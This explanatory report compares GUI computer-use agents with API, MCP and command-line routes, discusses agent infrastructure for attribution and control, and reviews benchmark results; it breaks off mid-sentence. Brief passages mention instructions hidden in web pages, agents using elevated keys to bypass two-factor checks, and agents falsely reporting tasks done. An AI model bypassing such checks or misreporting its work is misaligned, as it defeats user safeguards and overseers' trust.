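# Do AI agents that can operate a screen still need dedicated infrastructure to be capable?

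## Computer use, APIs and agent infrastructure explained

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended settings, such as buying goods online, instead of only answering a user in text. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a surrounding program that performs the actions the model outputs. Such an agent can operate software in two main ways. It can use the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, menus and buttons that people use. It can also use an application programming interface (API), a documented set of calls by which one program operates another. A computer-use agent works through the GUI. It receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions, and it sometimes uses other tools as well.

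Companies have also begun to build interfaces and protocols specifically for agents. Whether agents need these to be capable depends on how much they can do through the same screens people use, and on what counts as infrastructure, since the term covers much more than faster ways to operate software.

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference between the two routes with one task, booking a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar for 4 p.m. on March 8.

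### Booking through the screen

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control by the company's Claude models, describes how the process works. A developer prepares a desktop, usually inside a container that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine. The developer's program then sends Claude the user's request and a list of 17 available actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting. Claude returns a short structured message, such as a left click at a certain pair of pixel coordinates, and the program, rather than the model, performs the click and sends back the result.

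For the March 8 meeting, the loop might run as follows:

1. The model requests a screenshot, and the program returns an image of the calendar open in a browser.
2. The model locates the 4 p.m. slot in the image and returns a click, say 640 pixels across and 410 down.
3. The program clicks there and takes a new screenshot, which shows an empty event form.
4. The model returns the title to type, then the clicks that set the end time and press the save button.
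5. A last screenshot shows the meeting in the grid. The model requests no more actions and tells the user that the meeting is booked.

If the calendar opens on the wrong week, the agent needs extra turns to reach March. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* describe nearly the same loop for their companies' models, so the design isn't specific to Claude.

The loop depends on the program handling coordinates and action order correctly. The model's coordinates refer to pixels in the screenshot it receives, so a program that shrinks the image before sending it must scale the coordinates back up, or the click will land in the wrong place. For this reason, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of the loop. The model can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program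 must run them in order and stop at the first failure, because the typed text goes into whatever the click selected.

Some failures produce no error. If an agent clicks the wrong slot, the program registers a normal click, and only the next screenshot can reveal the mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests that developers instruct it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after each step.

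### Booking through an API

On the API route the model receives text instead of pictures. Its prompt contains a description of each available function: the name, what the function does, and the parameters it takes. For Google Calendar the relevant function inserts an event. Google's *Create events*, a guide for programmers, asks for a calendar identifier (the word "primary" will do for the user's main calendar) and an event, of which only the start and end times are compulsory. The model picks the function and fills in the event, roughly like this:

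```
{
  "summary": "LLM Agent",
  "start": {"dateTime": "2025-03-08T16:00:00", "timeZone": "Europe/Zurich"},
  "end":   {"dateTime": "2025-03-08T17:00:00", "timeZone": "Europe/Zurich"}
}
```

The surrounding program adds proof that the user has authorized it to change the calendar, and sends the request to Google's server. This single call replaces the whole sequence of looking and clicking. If it succeeds, the server returns a record of the new event, which the model reads before reporting to the user.

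This is simpler, but the agent can still make mistakes. The user in the example never mentioned a time zone. On the screen, the calendar's settings supply one, but according to Google's *Events*, the reference page for the function, a timed event needs either a named zone or an offset. The agent therefore has to look the zone up or guess. If the user also wants a video link, the agent has to set a separate version number to 1, because the server otherwise ignores the video details in the request. The default is 0, so an agent that overlooks this creates a meeting without a link and still gets a response that looks like success.

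Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, regard APIs as the most legible way for an agent to act. An API call names the operation and its arguments, so the service can authenticate the caller, check the request and record it. A click at screen coordinates (640, 410) does not carry that information. Zhu and Cai also point out that a call can be valid in form and still wrong in meaning. An API agent is also limited to the functions that a developer has exposed, while a GUI agent can in principle operate any visible control.

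### Forms in between

Many agents combine the two routes or work somewhere between them. Web pages offer the most common middle ground. Besides displaying a page, a browser holds its code and an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements used by software for blind people. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model this tree as text, with a reference for each link, button and text box. The model can then click a save button by its reference, without finding it in an image.

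Unlike a pair of coordinates, a reference still works when the layout shifts, but it expires when the page changes substantially. Drawings, remote desktops and some embedded frames often have no useful entry in the tree, so the model has to go back to coordinates. The same tool can set the value of a form field directly and, if the developer enables it, run JavaScript inside the page. An agent that does either is no longer a screen-only agent, meaning a computer-use agent limited to the actions a person could take at the screen.

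Agents can also combine screen control with code and command-line tools. OpenAI describes a set-up in which the model writes short scripts to control the browser, which suits repetitive jobs such as entering the same appointment in twelve different weeks. Anthropic's sample request for screen control also gives Claude a text editor and a command line, which the company says Claude typically uses alongside the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how an agent that starts from the command line can also open Mac applications and click through them.

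A hybrid agent may use both the screen and programmatic access within one task. Programmatic access here means any way of operating software without its screen, whether by API calls, tools, commands or scripts. The distinction matters when reading test results, because a product with "computer use" in its name may do part of its work at the command line.

Google built its calendar API for human programmers, and agents began using it later. An agent-native interface is programmatic access designed for agents from the start. Zhu and Cai discuss an early example, SWE-agent, a research system for repairing software. Its developers wrote commands specifically for a language model to search, edit and test a codebase.

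Two further forms, wrappers and packaged skills, add less new access than their names might suggest. A wrapper puts an API-like function on top of a program that has only a GUI. Zhang and colleagues imagine an accounting application in which an agent requests a report for two dates and hidden automation works through the menus. The agent only has to make a simple call, but a redesign of the menus can still break the wrapper. A packaged skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents skills as a way for agents to apply a team's expertise. A skill for appointments might contain the office's rules on meeting length and whom to invite, but it would not give the agent access to a calendar it could not already reach.

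### The Model Context Protocol

Programmatic access can require a separate connection between each agent application and each service. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes how model providers each adopted their own format for tool calls while services each kept their own interface. With five applications and ten services, developers could have to build fifty connections. A shared protocol reduces this to fifteen implementations, one for each application and one for each service.

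The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard of this type. It standardizes how an agent finds and calls tools. A server offers a list of tools with descriptions and parameters, which the agent's application fetches and shows to the model. The model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters, and the application sends the call to the server. For the March 8 meeting, an MCP server would most likely turn that call into the same Google request as before, and the ordinary API would still create the event. The revision of July 28, 2026 also lets a server request input or confirmation partway through a call, for instance when the user has two calendars and it is unclear which to use.

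Agents can use MCP to work through either a GUI or an API. Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, has an MCP server that lets an agent click, hover over and drag the elements of a web page. We can therefore infer little from an agent's use of MCP about whether it works through a GUI. This overlap is also a reason to be careful with a comparison by Yang and colleagues, who rate agent protocols level with or above APIs and GUIs on every property they consider, including the range of operations. Their ratings are ticks and crosses with no measurements behind them, and an MCP server offers only the functions its builder included.

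Other protocols connect agents to one another. With Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025, a user's agent could ask a dental practice's agent for an available appointment. Zhu and Cai caution that neither protocol shows that the tool or agent at the other end is trustworthy.

### What agent infrastructure includes

With the dental appointment, unlike the calendar entry, the practice may want to know who will pay if nobody turns up, and the patient may want to approve the time before the agent commits to it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) address problems like these in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with their environments and what effects they have there. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer by changing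 the conditions for everybody rather than by training individual drivers. Their definition excludes whatever an agent needs just to run, such as memory systems and cloud computing.

Their first function is attribution, which connects actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. Identity binding would link an agent to a legal person, so that the practice could find somebody responsible for a missed appointment. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only for good reason. Certification would support claims about an agent, for example that it deletes medical details after use. An agent ID would identify one running instance of an agent and could carry its certificates.

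The second function is to shape interactions. Agent channels would separate agents' traffic from other traffic to a service. Oversight layers would detect when a person should step in and let them do so, for example by rejecting an appointment at the wrong clinic. Chan and colleagues also include commitment devices and communication between agents. Commitment devices, such as deposits in escrow, make promises enforceable.

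The third function is to detect and remedy harm, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. Google Calendar already has a modest rollback. When an organizer deletes an event, the calendar keeps its details under the status "cancelled" so the organizer can restore it. No comparable rollback exists for an invitation that a guest has already read and acted on.

APIs and tools take up little of this catalogue. Only one of its nine types of infrastructure, agent channels, deals directly with the interface between an agent and an existing service, with MCP as one example. An ordinary API like Google's arguably falls outside the definition, since nobody designed it to influence agents and Chan and colleagues count tools as part of an agent's environment. The catalogue is also mainly a research agenda, with much more on what each type could do than evidence of how well any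 of them works.

### Three kinds of infrastructure

A different grouping is more useful for asking what infrastructure adds to capability. The grouping below is this report's own, not Chan and colleagues'. Unlike their definition, it includes ordinary APIs.

| Kind | What it includes | For a dental appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Operating access | APIs, command-line tools, MCP servers and other means of operating software | The call that enters the appointment |
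| Standing with others | Identity, certification, payment, agreements and communication between agents | The practice's grounds for accepting a booking and a deposit from an agent |
| Control | Logs, limits, approval, interruption, incident reports and reversal | The patient's chance to approve the time, or to cancel it afterwards |

Some systems belong in more than one row. Google's authorization rules give a program access to a calendar and can restrict that access to events. An agent channel might give agents a convenient interface and also let the provider block them in an emergency without blocking other users. Separate evidence is needed to show whether such arrangements make agents governable, meaning that people can attribute, limit, interrupt and undo their actions.

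We distinguish these kinds of infrastructure because an agent's skill with a screen affects the need for each very differently. An agent that never misplaces a click could enter the dental appointment without any API, but the practice would still not know whom to bill if the patient failed to appear.

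## The argument that infrastructure adds little capability

Companies are building infrastructure for agents that still make a lot of mistakes. One worry is that this infrastructure will already be in place when much stronger agents arrive. Suppose a firm connects a mediocre agent to its payroll, bank and suppliers. Little goes wrong, mostly because the agent can't do much. When the firm swaps in a far better model, the new agent gets every connection and permission at once, before anybody has seen how it behaves. Zhu and Cai point out that people use "more agentic" for several different changes, including a stronger model and access to a more consequential environment, and that neither of these implies the other. In the payroll example, a weak model has broad credentials.

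Chan and colleagues treat the same head start as a benefit because infrastructure could prepare society for more advanced agents. But they accept that developers could put off infrastructure for abilities that are still far away. Commitment devices, for example, are most useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements.

One answer to the worry that infrastructure will make agents more capable is that a lack of it never held them back. A more capable future agent could open a company's payroll program and click through it as an employee does, so connections built for agents would add little to what it could do. It would still need a login, but a dedicated connection would require permission too. On this view, infrastructure mainly gives people better ways to watch and stop agents, and building it early does more good than harm.

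A short search found no source that makes this argument from start to finish. The version below combines claims that different authors made for different purposes, and some of those authors would reject the conclusion. Chan and colleagues (2025) come closest. They observed that agents had difficulty with human interfaces and might therefore benefit from special channels, but that this could soon change. They took this as a reason to promote agent channels quickly, and did not conclude that infrastructure adds little capability.

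### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Reach: whatever an agent could do through special interfaces, it can do through the ones people use.
2. Success: it completes about as many tasks that way.
3. Cost: the remaining difference in price and speed does not matter.
4. Control: infrastructure makes an agent's actions easier to attribute, limit and stop.

Therefore infrastructure adds more governability than capability.

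*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) makes the boldest claim about what agents can reach through a screen. It argues that they can operate any software with screen, keyboard and mouse, and that this includes physical environments once a program displays them. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote four such programs, including a viewer for moving through a 3D scene, and entered one agent design in four research competitions, where it placed first, second, third and sixth. This is impressive reach, but the agent relied on screens that the researchers had built for it, and those are rather like infrastructure themselves. Some of the buttons also ran specialized tools, including a model that outlines objects in video.

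A more modest version of the argument applies to ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues note that many legacy and proprietary systems offer no API, and that system-level operations on phones often require special administrator rights. a16z's *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* makes the commercial case that agents fit into existing workflows without custom integration, though a16z is a venture capital firm with a financial interest in such claims. Even critics of screen control accept part of the premise. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, find that web APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than the pages themselves. But these points show only that some actions are available on screen and not through APIs. The premise also requires everything an API offers to be available on screen, which is false wherever a function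 has no visible control or a service does not allow agents.

Aggarwal and Welleck expect "sufficiently capable" agents to be equally successful through either interface. When they compared the two interfaces on tasks from the four competitions, the results were within four points of each other. They rely on a benchmark from the company NeoCognition for ordinary software. The phrase "sufficiently capable" makes their claim hard to test, because a defender can blame any gap on an agent that isn't capable enough yet. A fairer test is whether the gap shrinks as models improve.

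The cost premise has the least support. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that efficiency may differ. Reflex, a company that promotes the API route, reports in *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* that one job took 551,000 tokens by screen and 12,000 by API. (Developers pay for a model's input and output by the token.) A defender of the premise could accept these figures, because a job that saves $50 of somebody's time is worth automating at either a dollar or two cents. The difference matters only for jobs worth more than the API price but less than the screen price, so the premise depends on how many of those there are.

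The case that agents need dedicated infrastructure for control rests mainly on Chan and colleagues. They argue that separate channels allow monitoring and emergency blocking, and that human interfaces give attackers more places to hide instructions, such as in imperceptible changes to a web page. But programmatic access can also remove safeguards. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent calling a website's internal API with an elevated key can bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it on the page. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a related point in favour of screens, which is that people can follow an agent's work and step in more easily when both use the same interface.

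The control premise is also in tension with the other three. If agents do just as well at the screen, they have no reason of their own to use a channel where a provider can watch and stop them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that channels are less effective when few agents use them, and suggest attracting agents with higher rate limits, meaning more requests per minute than human interfaces allow. But a higher rate limit would also let agents with a lot of work get more done, contrary to the argument's claim that infrastructure adds little capability.

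### Three senses of capability

Whether the argument works depends on what "capability" means. It can mean that an agent can do a task at all, does it reliably, or does it at scale within a budget.

Zhu and Cai insist on the difference between whether an agent can complete a task and how often it does. One completed run shows that the task is feasible but is little evidence of how often the agent will succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p^k*. At a 90 percent success rate, it would complete eight runs in a row only 43 percent of the time. Two interfaces can therefore both make a task possible while only one makes the agent reliable enough to work unsupervised.

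Even when two interfaces are equally reliable, an agent can sometimes finish a job within its budget and deadline through only one of them. In a hypothetical case, a town has $1,000 to move 40,000 parking permits from an old program to a new one by Monday morning. An agent gets 99% of the permits right whether it uses the new program's screen or an API. Each permit takes four minutes and costs 25 cents through the screen, compared with two seconds and half a cent through the API. The whole job would therefore take about 2,700 hours of agent time and cost $10,000 through the screen, compared with about 22 hours and $200 through the API.

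The API makes the work here faster and cheaper, though it doesn't make the agent more reliable or make anything possible that was impossible before. With the API, a single agent finishes in about 22 hours for $200. At the screen, one agent would need 111 days. The town could run 56 agents in parallel and finish over the weekend, but that would cost $10,000, and the budget covers only 4,000 permits.

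A village with 40 permits would pay $10 and wait less than three hours, so it would hardly notice the difference. Whether the cost premise holds therefore depends on the size of the job as well as the agent, and can't be determined from a single price ratio.

### Uplift, and why API against screen does not measure it

To test the argument we need to know what infrastructure adds to an agent that can already use the screen. Call this gain the uplift:

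```
uplift = success with screen and infrastructure
         − success with the screen alone
```

Measuring the uplift from infrastructure requires keeping everything else the same: the model, the tasks, the limits on time and money, and the verifier, which is the script that checks the final state of the software. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of interfaces built for agents, follows much of this design. It varies the interface while keeping the task, the agent and the verifier fixed, whereas most earlier work varied the agent and kept the interface fixed. The agent must also keep its screen both with and without the infrastructure.

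In the parking example, the API provides no uplift on a single permit, because the agent is right 99 percent of the time with or without it. But if success means a correct permit within the town's budget, the same agent with the same software succeeds on 3,960 of the 40,000 permits using the screen alone and 39,600 using the API, an uplift of 89 percentage points.

Many experiments compare an agent that has only an API with one that has only a screen. This measures the effect of replacing the screen with the API, which can be negative even when adding the API to the screen would help. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, an agent can do 50 by either route, 15 only through the screen, 10 only through the API, and 25 by neither. It completes 65 tasks with only the screen and 60 with only the API, a loss of five. With both, it completes 75 if it always picks a route that works, a gain of ten over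 the screen alone.

In general, the direct comparison gives the number of tasks that only the API can do minus the number that only the screen can do. A measure of uplift shouldn't subtract the screen-only tasks, because an agent given the API still has its screen. A hybrid agent may score below 75 if it chooses badly between the API and the screen. It may also score above 75, since some of the 25 failures may be tasks with one step that needs the API and another that needs the screen.

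The direct comparison also depends heavily on how complete the tools are. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the best screen agent passed 59.1 percent of tasks and the best command-line agent passed 48.2 percent. After the researchers filled gaps in the command-line skills, the command-line agent passed 69.3 percent, overtaking the unchanged screen agent.

The effect of adding infrastructure should also be distinguished from the effect of restricting access. Lù and colleagues suggest that an interface for agents might deliberately allow fewer actions than a human user has. Agents lose nothing if a website adds such an interface and keeps its ordinary pages open to them. If the website also closes those pages to agents, they may end up less capable than before, but because of the closure rather than the new interface.

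### What would refute each premise

| Premise | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Reach | A substantial set of useful tasks that an agent completes with infrastructure and cannot complete at the screen in any number of attempts |
| Success | A large uplift on tasks the agent can sometimes do at the screen, which persists as models improve |
| Cost | Many jobs that people would give an agent at the API's price and speed but not at the screen's |
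| Control | Agents that are no easier to attribute, limit or stop when they use infrastructure, or that routinely get around it through the screen |

Each premise affects the argument differently. If only the cost premise fails, the argument still holds in a narrower form, that infrastructure adds little to what an agent can do in a single attempt. If only the control premise fails, infrastructure adds little of anything, which would be a reason not to build it. The reach premise can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill, for example when a service accepts bookings only from agents that can show whom they act for.

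The conclusion that infrastructure adds more governability than capability is also vaguer than it looks, because the two have no common unit. Capability is measured in tasks completed, and governability in things like how fast a person can halt an agent or how much of its work they can undo. The sensible reading is that infrastructure increases capability a little and governability a lot, each judged on its own terms.

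### The case for rebuilding software and the web for agents

Some researchers think that screen control is the wrong foundation, however good agents become at it. Lù and colleagues argue this for the web. A screenshot leaves out anything the page isn't displaying, such as the entries of a closed menu. The page's underlying code contains more, but it can exceed a million tokens, and at $2 per million, an agent that reads that much at each of twenty steps costs about $40 per task. They propose an Agentic Web Interface, which would give the agent a compact description of the page and let it request images only at the size it needs. Websites could also queue agents so that they don't slow the site down for people.

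The $40 figure is a worst case for agents that read a page's entire code. It is weak evidence against screen-only agents, since Lù and colleagues say that screenshots use few tokens. They also object that MCP is stateless, so an agent would have to fetch a list of shoes again to sort it by price. Zhu and Cai note that a tool can provide continuity under a stateless protocol by returning a reference that the model passes back in its next call.

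In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue that the screen is the wrong default for many agent workflows in desktop software. They convert existing applications into command-line tools that still run the real program. Their central argument is that many finished products are structured files. A Draw.io diagram, for example, is a text file that lists shapes and connectors. If a verifier can read that file to check the work, an agent can often write it directly and has little need to drag boxes around a canvas. A command-line tool can also report the exact state of a project, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a screenshot, and keep a history of changes so that they can be undone.

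Yang, Fan and Huang limit the claim to software whose internals a developer can access. They accept that agents may still need the screen where a program's state is opaque or the result appears only in pixels. *Position: Digital Agents Require Unified Agent-Native Environments*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a computer for agents on which screen and text access work on the same underlying state. Neither proposal depends on screen agents being unable to do the work. The promised gains are mostly in reliability and cost, so an advocate of rebuilding could accept that screen agents can reach existing software and still reject the argument that infrastructure adds little capability.

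Websites' defences can keep out even an agent that can operate a screen. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a web that actively resists agents through blanket blocking and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines. It reports that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, began in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless a site permits them. The paper proposes a redesign in which an agent states in each request who it is, whom it represents and what it intends, and in return gets the same right of access as that person, subject to rate limits. The Cloudflare example is weaker evidence about screen-operating agents, because crawlers collect pages in bulk, while these agents click through one user's browser. Still, getting better at operating a screen does not give an agent permission to use a site. *Agentic Web* (2025)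 describes a more cooperative arrangement, in which publishers offer endpoints for agents and rely less on agents scraping pages, a method that breaks easily.

Some of the infrastructure proposed for agents is meant to control them rather than make them more capable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) calls today's screen agents a "bridge technology" and predicts operating systems and even hardware designed for machine users. Its list of future infrastructure includes task protocols, but also persistent identities for agents, explicit permissions, action logs that others can audit, and rules on what an agent may perceive, remember and execute. Someone who thinks infrastructure adds little capability could still accept most of that list.

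## Success on the same tasks through a screen and through programs

The argument's second premise is that an agent completes about as many tasks at the screen as it would through special interfaces. Five recent studies compared screens or web pages with some form of programmatic access. Their results seem to conflict, but much of this is because the researchers gave their agents different tools, amounts of help and tests. On desktop software, the best screen agent's pass rate was 11 points higher than the best command-line agent's. On PowerPoint files, one model scored 17 points higher when it edited the file with code than when it worked at the screen.

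### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing a screen agent with a command-line agent requires the same controls as measuring uplift, including using the same model for both. *GUI vs. CLI* matched the goals, starting states and verifiers, and limited each agent to the actions of its own interface.

The wording of a goal can favour one interface. An instruction to choose "Tracks", then "Add New", then "Mono Track" helps an agent that is looking at the audio editor Audacity, but is useless to one that types commands. To avoid this, the researchers described only the result, such as three new tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order. They also dropped tasks that had no real counterpart in the other interface. These choices made the comparison fairer, but dropping those tasks left out what only one interface can do.

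Small differences in the starting state can change scores a lot, and one agent can be at a disadvantage even when it starts with the same files as another. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, compared two ways of supplying a drawing in 60 screen tasks where an agent builds a model from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.0 out of 100 when it had to find and open the drawing as a file, and 31.7 when the drawing was in its instructions. The change made less difference on the command line, where agents could already open image files directly.

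The verifier has to accept a correct result whichever way the agent produced it, which is hard to ensure. One task in *GUI vs. CLI* asked for a sphere labelled "Planet" in FreeCAD, a program for designing 3D parts. FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a visible label, and a sphere created through the screen gets the internal name "Sphere" by default. The command-line agent made a sphere whose internal name was "Planet". The verifier searched for an object named "Sphere", found none, and marked every check on it as failed. The researchers count this as the agent's error because it didn't follow a convention of the program. But the instruction didn't mention the internal name, so one could equally say that the verifier wrongly relied on the screen's defaults.

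Strict verifiers can also hide what agents are able to do. Gao and colleagues wrote two command-line versions of four tasks, each to design a circuit-board enclosure. One version required agents to work through four named programs in order and deliver 18 files, and all seven models failed all four tasks. In one of these failures, the agent submitted a 478-byte log file when the task required at least 500 bytes. The other version let agents use any software and checked only the finished design, and 13 of the 28 attempts succeeded.

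The permitted actions are the hardest to settle because no choice is neutral. A screen agent that opens a terminal and types code into it isn't really working through the screen any more, so *GUI vs. CLI* forbade this. Programmatic access can mean a fixed set of commands or any code the agent can write, and we can infer little about one from a result for the other.

Limits on effort raise a similar problem. A short script can replace dozens of clicks, so giving both agents the same number of turns (calls to the model, each returning its next actions) would favour the one with the script. Gao and colleagues allowed 200 turns at the screen and 100 on the command line for most tasks. That seems reasonable, but there is no particular reason the ratio should be two to one.

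### Agents limited to ready-made commands

The desktop study covers 440 tasks in 18 applications, including LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP, Zoom and Chrome. The screen agents received screenshots of an Ubuntu desktop and could only click, drag, scroll, type and use keyboard shortcuts. The command-line agents had to use the tools from Yang, Fan and Huang's CLI-Anything. The researchers call these tools "skills", a term that usually refers to packaged instructions, but the tools are working commands.

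The best screen agent's 59.1 percent came from GPT-5.4. The best command-line agent's 48.2 percent came from GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.5 at the screen. They did run three other models both ways:

| Model | Passed at the screen | Passed with commands | Time per task at the screen | Time per task with commands |
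|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 seconds | 209 seconds |

When both use the same model, screen agents lead command-line agents by 24 to 35 points, much more than the 11 points between the two best agents. The command-line agents were faster, but these averages include failed runs. Because those agents were instructed to stop and declare a task infeasible if they found no suitable command, some of their speed probably comes from giving up early.

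If we stopped here, the success premise would look too modest: screens would be better than programmatic access, and by a wide margin. However, the commands had large gaps. Each verifier consists of several checkpoints, such as whether a file contains a certain track name. The researchers went through the code of the commands and found that they could reliably satisfy only 37.6 percent of these checkpoints. (The best agent still passed 48.2 percent of the tasks, presumably because the tasks don't draw on every checkpoint equally often.)

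To measure how much this mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write the missing commands and repair the faulty ones. A person inspected each stage, and the work continued until the commands could satisfy every checkpoint. The same command-line agent then passed 69.3 percent of the tasks, a gain of 21 points, and its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds. The model and the tasks were the same, so the whole gain came from better commands.

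The 69.3 percent is an upper bound on how well an agent could do with commands like these. Whoever repaired them had seen what the verifiers would check, while a developer who writes commands for the public doesn't know in advance what people will ask for. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the repaired commands would work as well on new tasks. The comparison also still involves two different models, GPT-5.5 with commands and GPT-5.4 at the screen.

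I would put more weight on the failures that remained after the repair. The agent had a command for everything the verifiers tested, but it still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly, and it failed 31 percent of the tasks. Its success rate rose from 22 to 82 percent on note-taking and reference software, but fell from 47 to 42 percent on spreadsheets and stayed at 35 percent on web tasks. The screen agent succeeded on 61 percent of the spreadsheet tasks and 88 percent of the web tasks.

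The two kinds of agent failed for different reasons. The researchers took 80 failed runs from the best agent of each kind and assigned each failure one main cause. On the command line, 94 percent of the failures came from commands that were missing or did not work as documented. In one of these runs, an agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file. The command for FreeCAD crashed because it tried to read the file as the tool's own text format, so the agent had no approved way to do the job.

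Of the screen agent's failures, 61 percent came from carrying out a procedure badly, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too soon. The other 39 percent came from not finding the right menu or control. One agent added three labels to an Audacity project, went through an export window and reported that it was done, but the exported file did not exist. The screen agent had the functions it needed, while the command-line agent's failures came mostly from flaws in the tools that people and models had written for it.

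In a test on 176 tasks, giving GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions, including which menus to use, cut its average time from 397 to 315 seconds but raised its success rate only from 59.7 to 60.2 percent. Not knowing the procedure apparently explained few of its failures. The agent still had to hit the right controls and keep track of where it was over a long sequence of actions.

The study's main limitation is that it forbade free coding. A command-line agent could use Python to read a file if absolutely necessary, but never to change one. After the crash in the relabelling task, most coding agents would try a short script. FreeCAD supports this, and agents in the engineering benchmark built entire assemblies that way, but the study's rules required the agent to give up. The restriction was reasonable, because an agent that can rewrite any file may bypass the interface being tested. But it means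 the 24 and 48 percent figures understate what programmatic access offers an agent with normal freedom to write code.

### Agents that may write their own code

Gao and colleagues let their command-line agents run any commands and scripts, while their screen agents used screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their benchmark contains 1,301 tasks in 26 programs for designing parts, buildings, circuits and 3D scenes, including AutoCAD, Revit and Blender. They tested seven models on only 306 of the tasks to save money. The score out of 100 is a success rate for most tasks, with partial credit for tasks that involve optimizing a design.

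All seven models scored lower at the screen. The table gives the results of the two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Kind of task | Opus 5, command line | Opus 5, screen | GPT-5.6 Sol, command line | GPT-5.6 Sol, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 48.6 | 40.5 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Work in one named program | 55.4 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 34.9 |
| Choose a suitable program | 33.3 | 18.8 | 33.3 | 6.2 |
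| Build from a drawing | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 |
| Optimize a design | 17.7 | 47.1 | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Coordinate several programs | 16.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Start without engineering software | 50.0 | not tested | 40.0 | not tested |
| Average turns per task | 33.5 | 107.9 | 28.1 | 82.1 |
| Average cost per task | $8.96 | $29.20 | $3.71 | $15.82 |

In the first row, the two interfaces had different tasks, so the command line's 8-point and 19-point leads can't be attributed to the interface alone. The command line had 158 tasks and the screen had 148, drawn separately. Some programs appear in only one set. OpenFOAM, which simulates fluids, has only command-line tasks, and the sculpting program ZBrush has only screen tasks. The ten tasks that start without engineering software also exist only for the command line.

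Without those ten tasks, both models score about 48 on the command line, nearly the same as before. Reweighting the remaining kinds of task to match the mix in the screen tests barely changes Opus 5's score either. So the mix of task types doesn't explain the gap, although differences between the programs or individual tasks might. The most useful comparison is the row for work in one named program, with 92 and 83 tasks. There the command line leads by 11 points for Opus 5 and 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

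The optimization tasks show how comparing scores can mislead when the tasks differ. Opus 5 scored 47.1 on them at the screen and 17.7 on the command line, but there are only 16 or 17 such tasks on each side, and the screen tasks include some in ZBrush that are scored generously. In one of these, the surface the agent starts with would already score 0.88 out of 1, so an agent that changes little and submits a valid file does very well. The reversal may therefore be due more to the ZBrush tasks than to the use of a screen.

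Weaker models often failed at the screen because they ran out of turns. Across all seven models, 55 percent of screen failures ended at the turn limit, compared with 36 percent of command-line failures. But the limit can't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score at the screen, because it reached the limit in only 24 of its 186 analysed failures across both interfaces. Even if all 24 had been screen tasks and extra turns had made every one succeed, its screen score would have risen to about 45, still below its 47.9 on the command line.

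The stronger models usually failed by declaring the task finished when the design was wrong. This accounted for 87 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74 percent of Opus 5's. Finding buttons was probably not the main difficulty. An accessibility tree lists the controls in text, but adding one to the screenshots on 100 screen tasks did not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which went from 29.8 to 29.1.

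A model's score on the command line was also a poor guide to its score at the screen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 on the command line, about the same as the two leaders, but 2.0 at the screen. The success premise is plainly false for that model, while for Opus 5 the difference between the two scores is small enough that better-matched tasks could change it noticeably.

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unmatched tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 do the same 120 tasks twice, once through the screen and once through programs. The tasks cover 12 PowerPoint presentations and include sorting a table and replacing a diagram with a simpler flowchart. At the screen, the model used the web version of PowerPoint. For the other route, it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and edited a copy of the file with a Python library and a packaged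 skill for presentations. The researchers call this second route the API baseline, but the agent never called PowerPoint. It edited the file directly, which the desktop study had forbidden.

The researchers graded each result against a rubric and counted a task as a success only if it got full marks:

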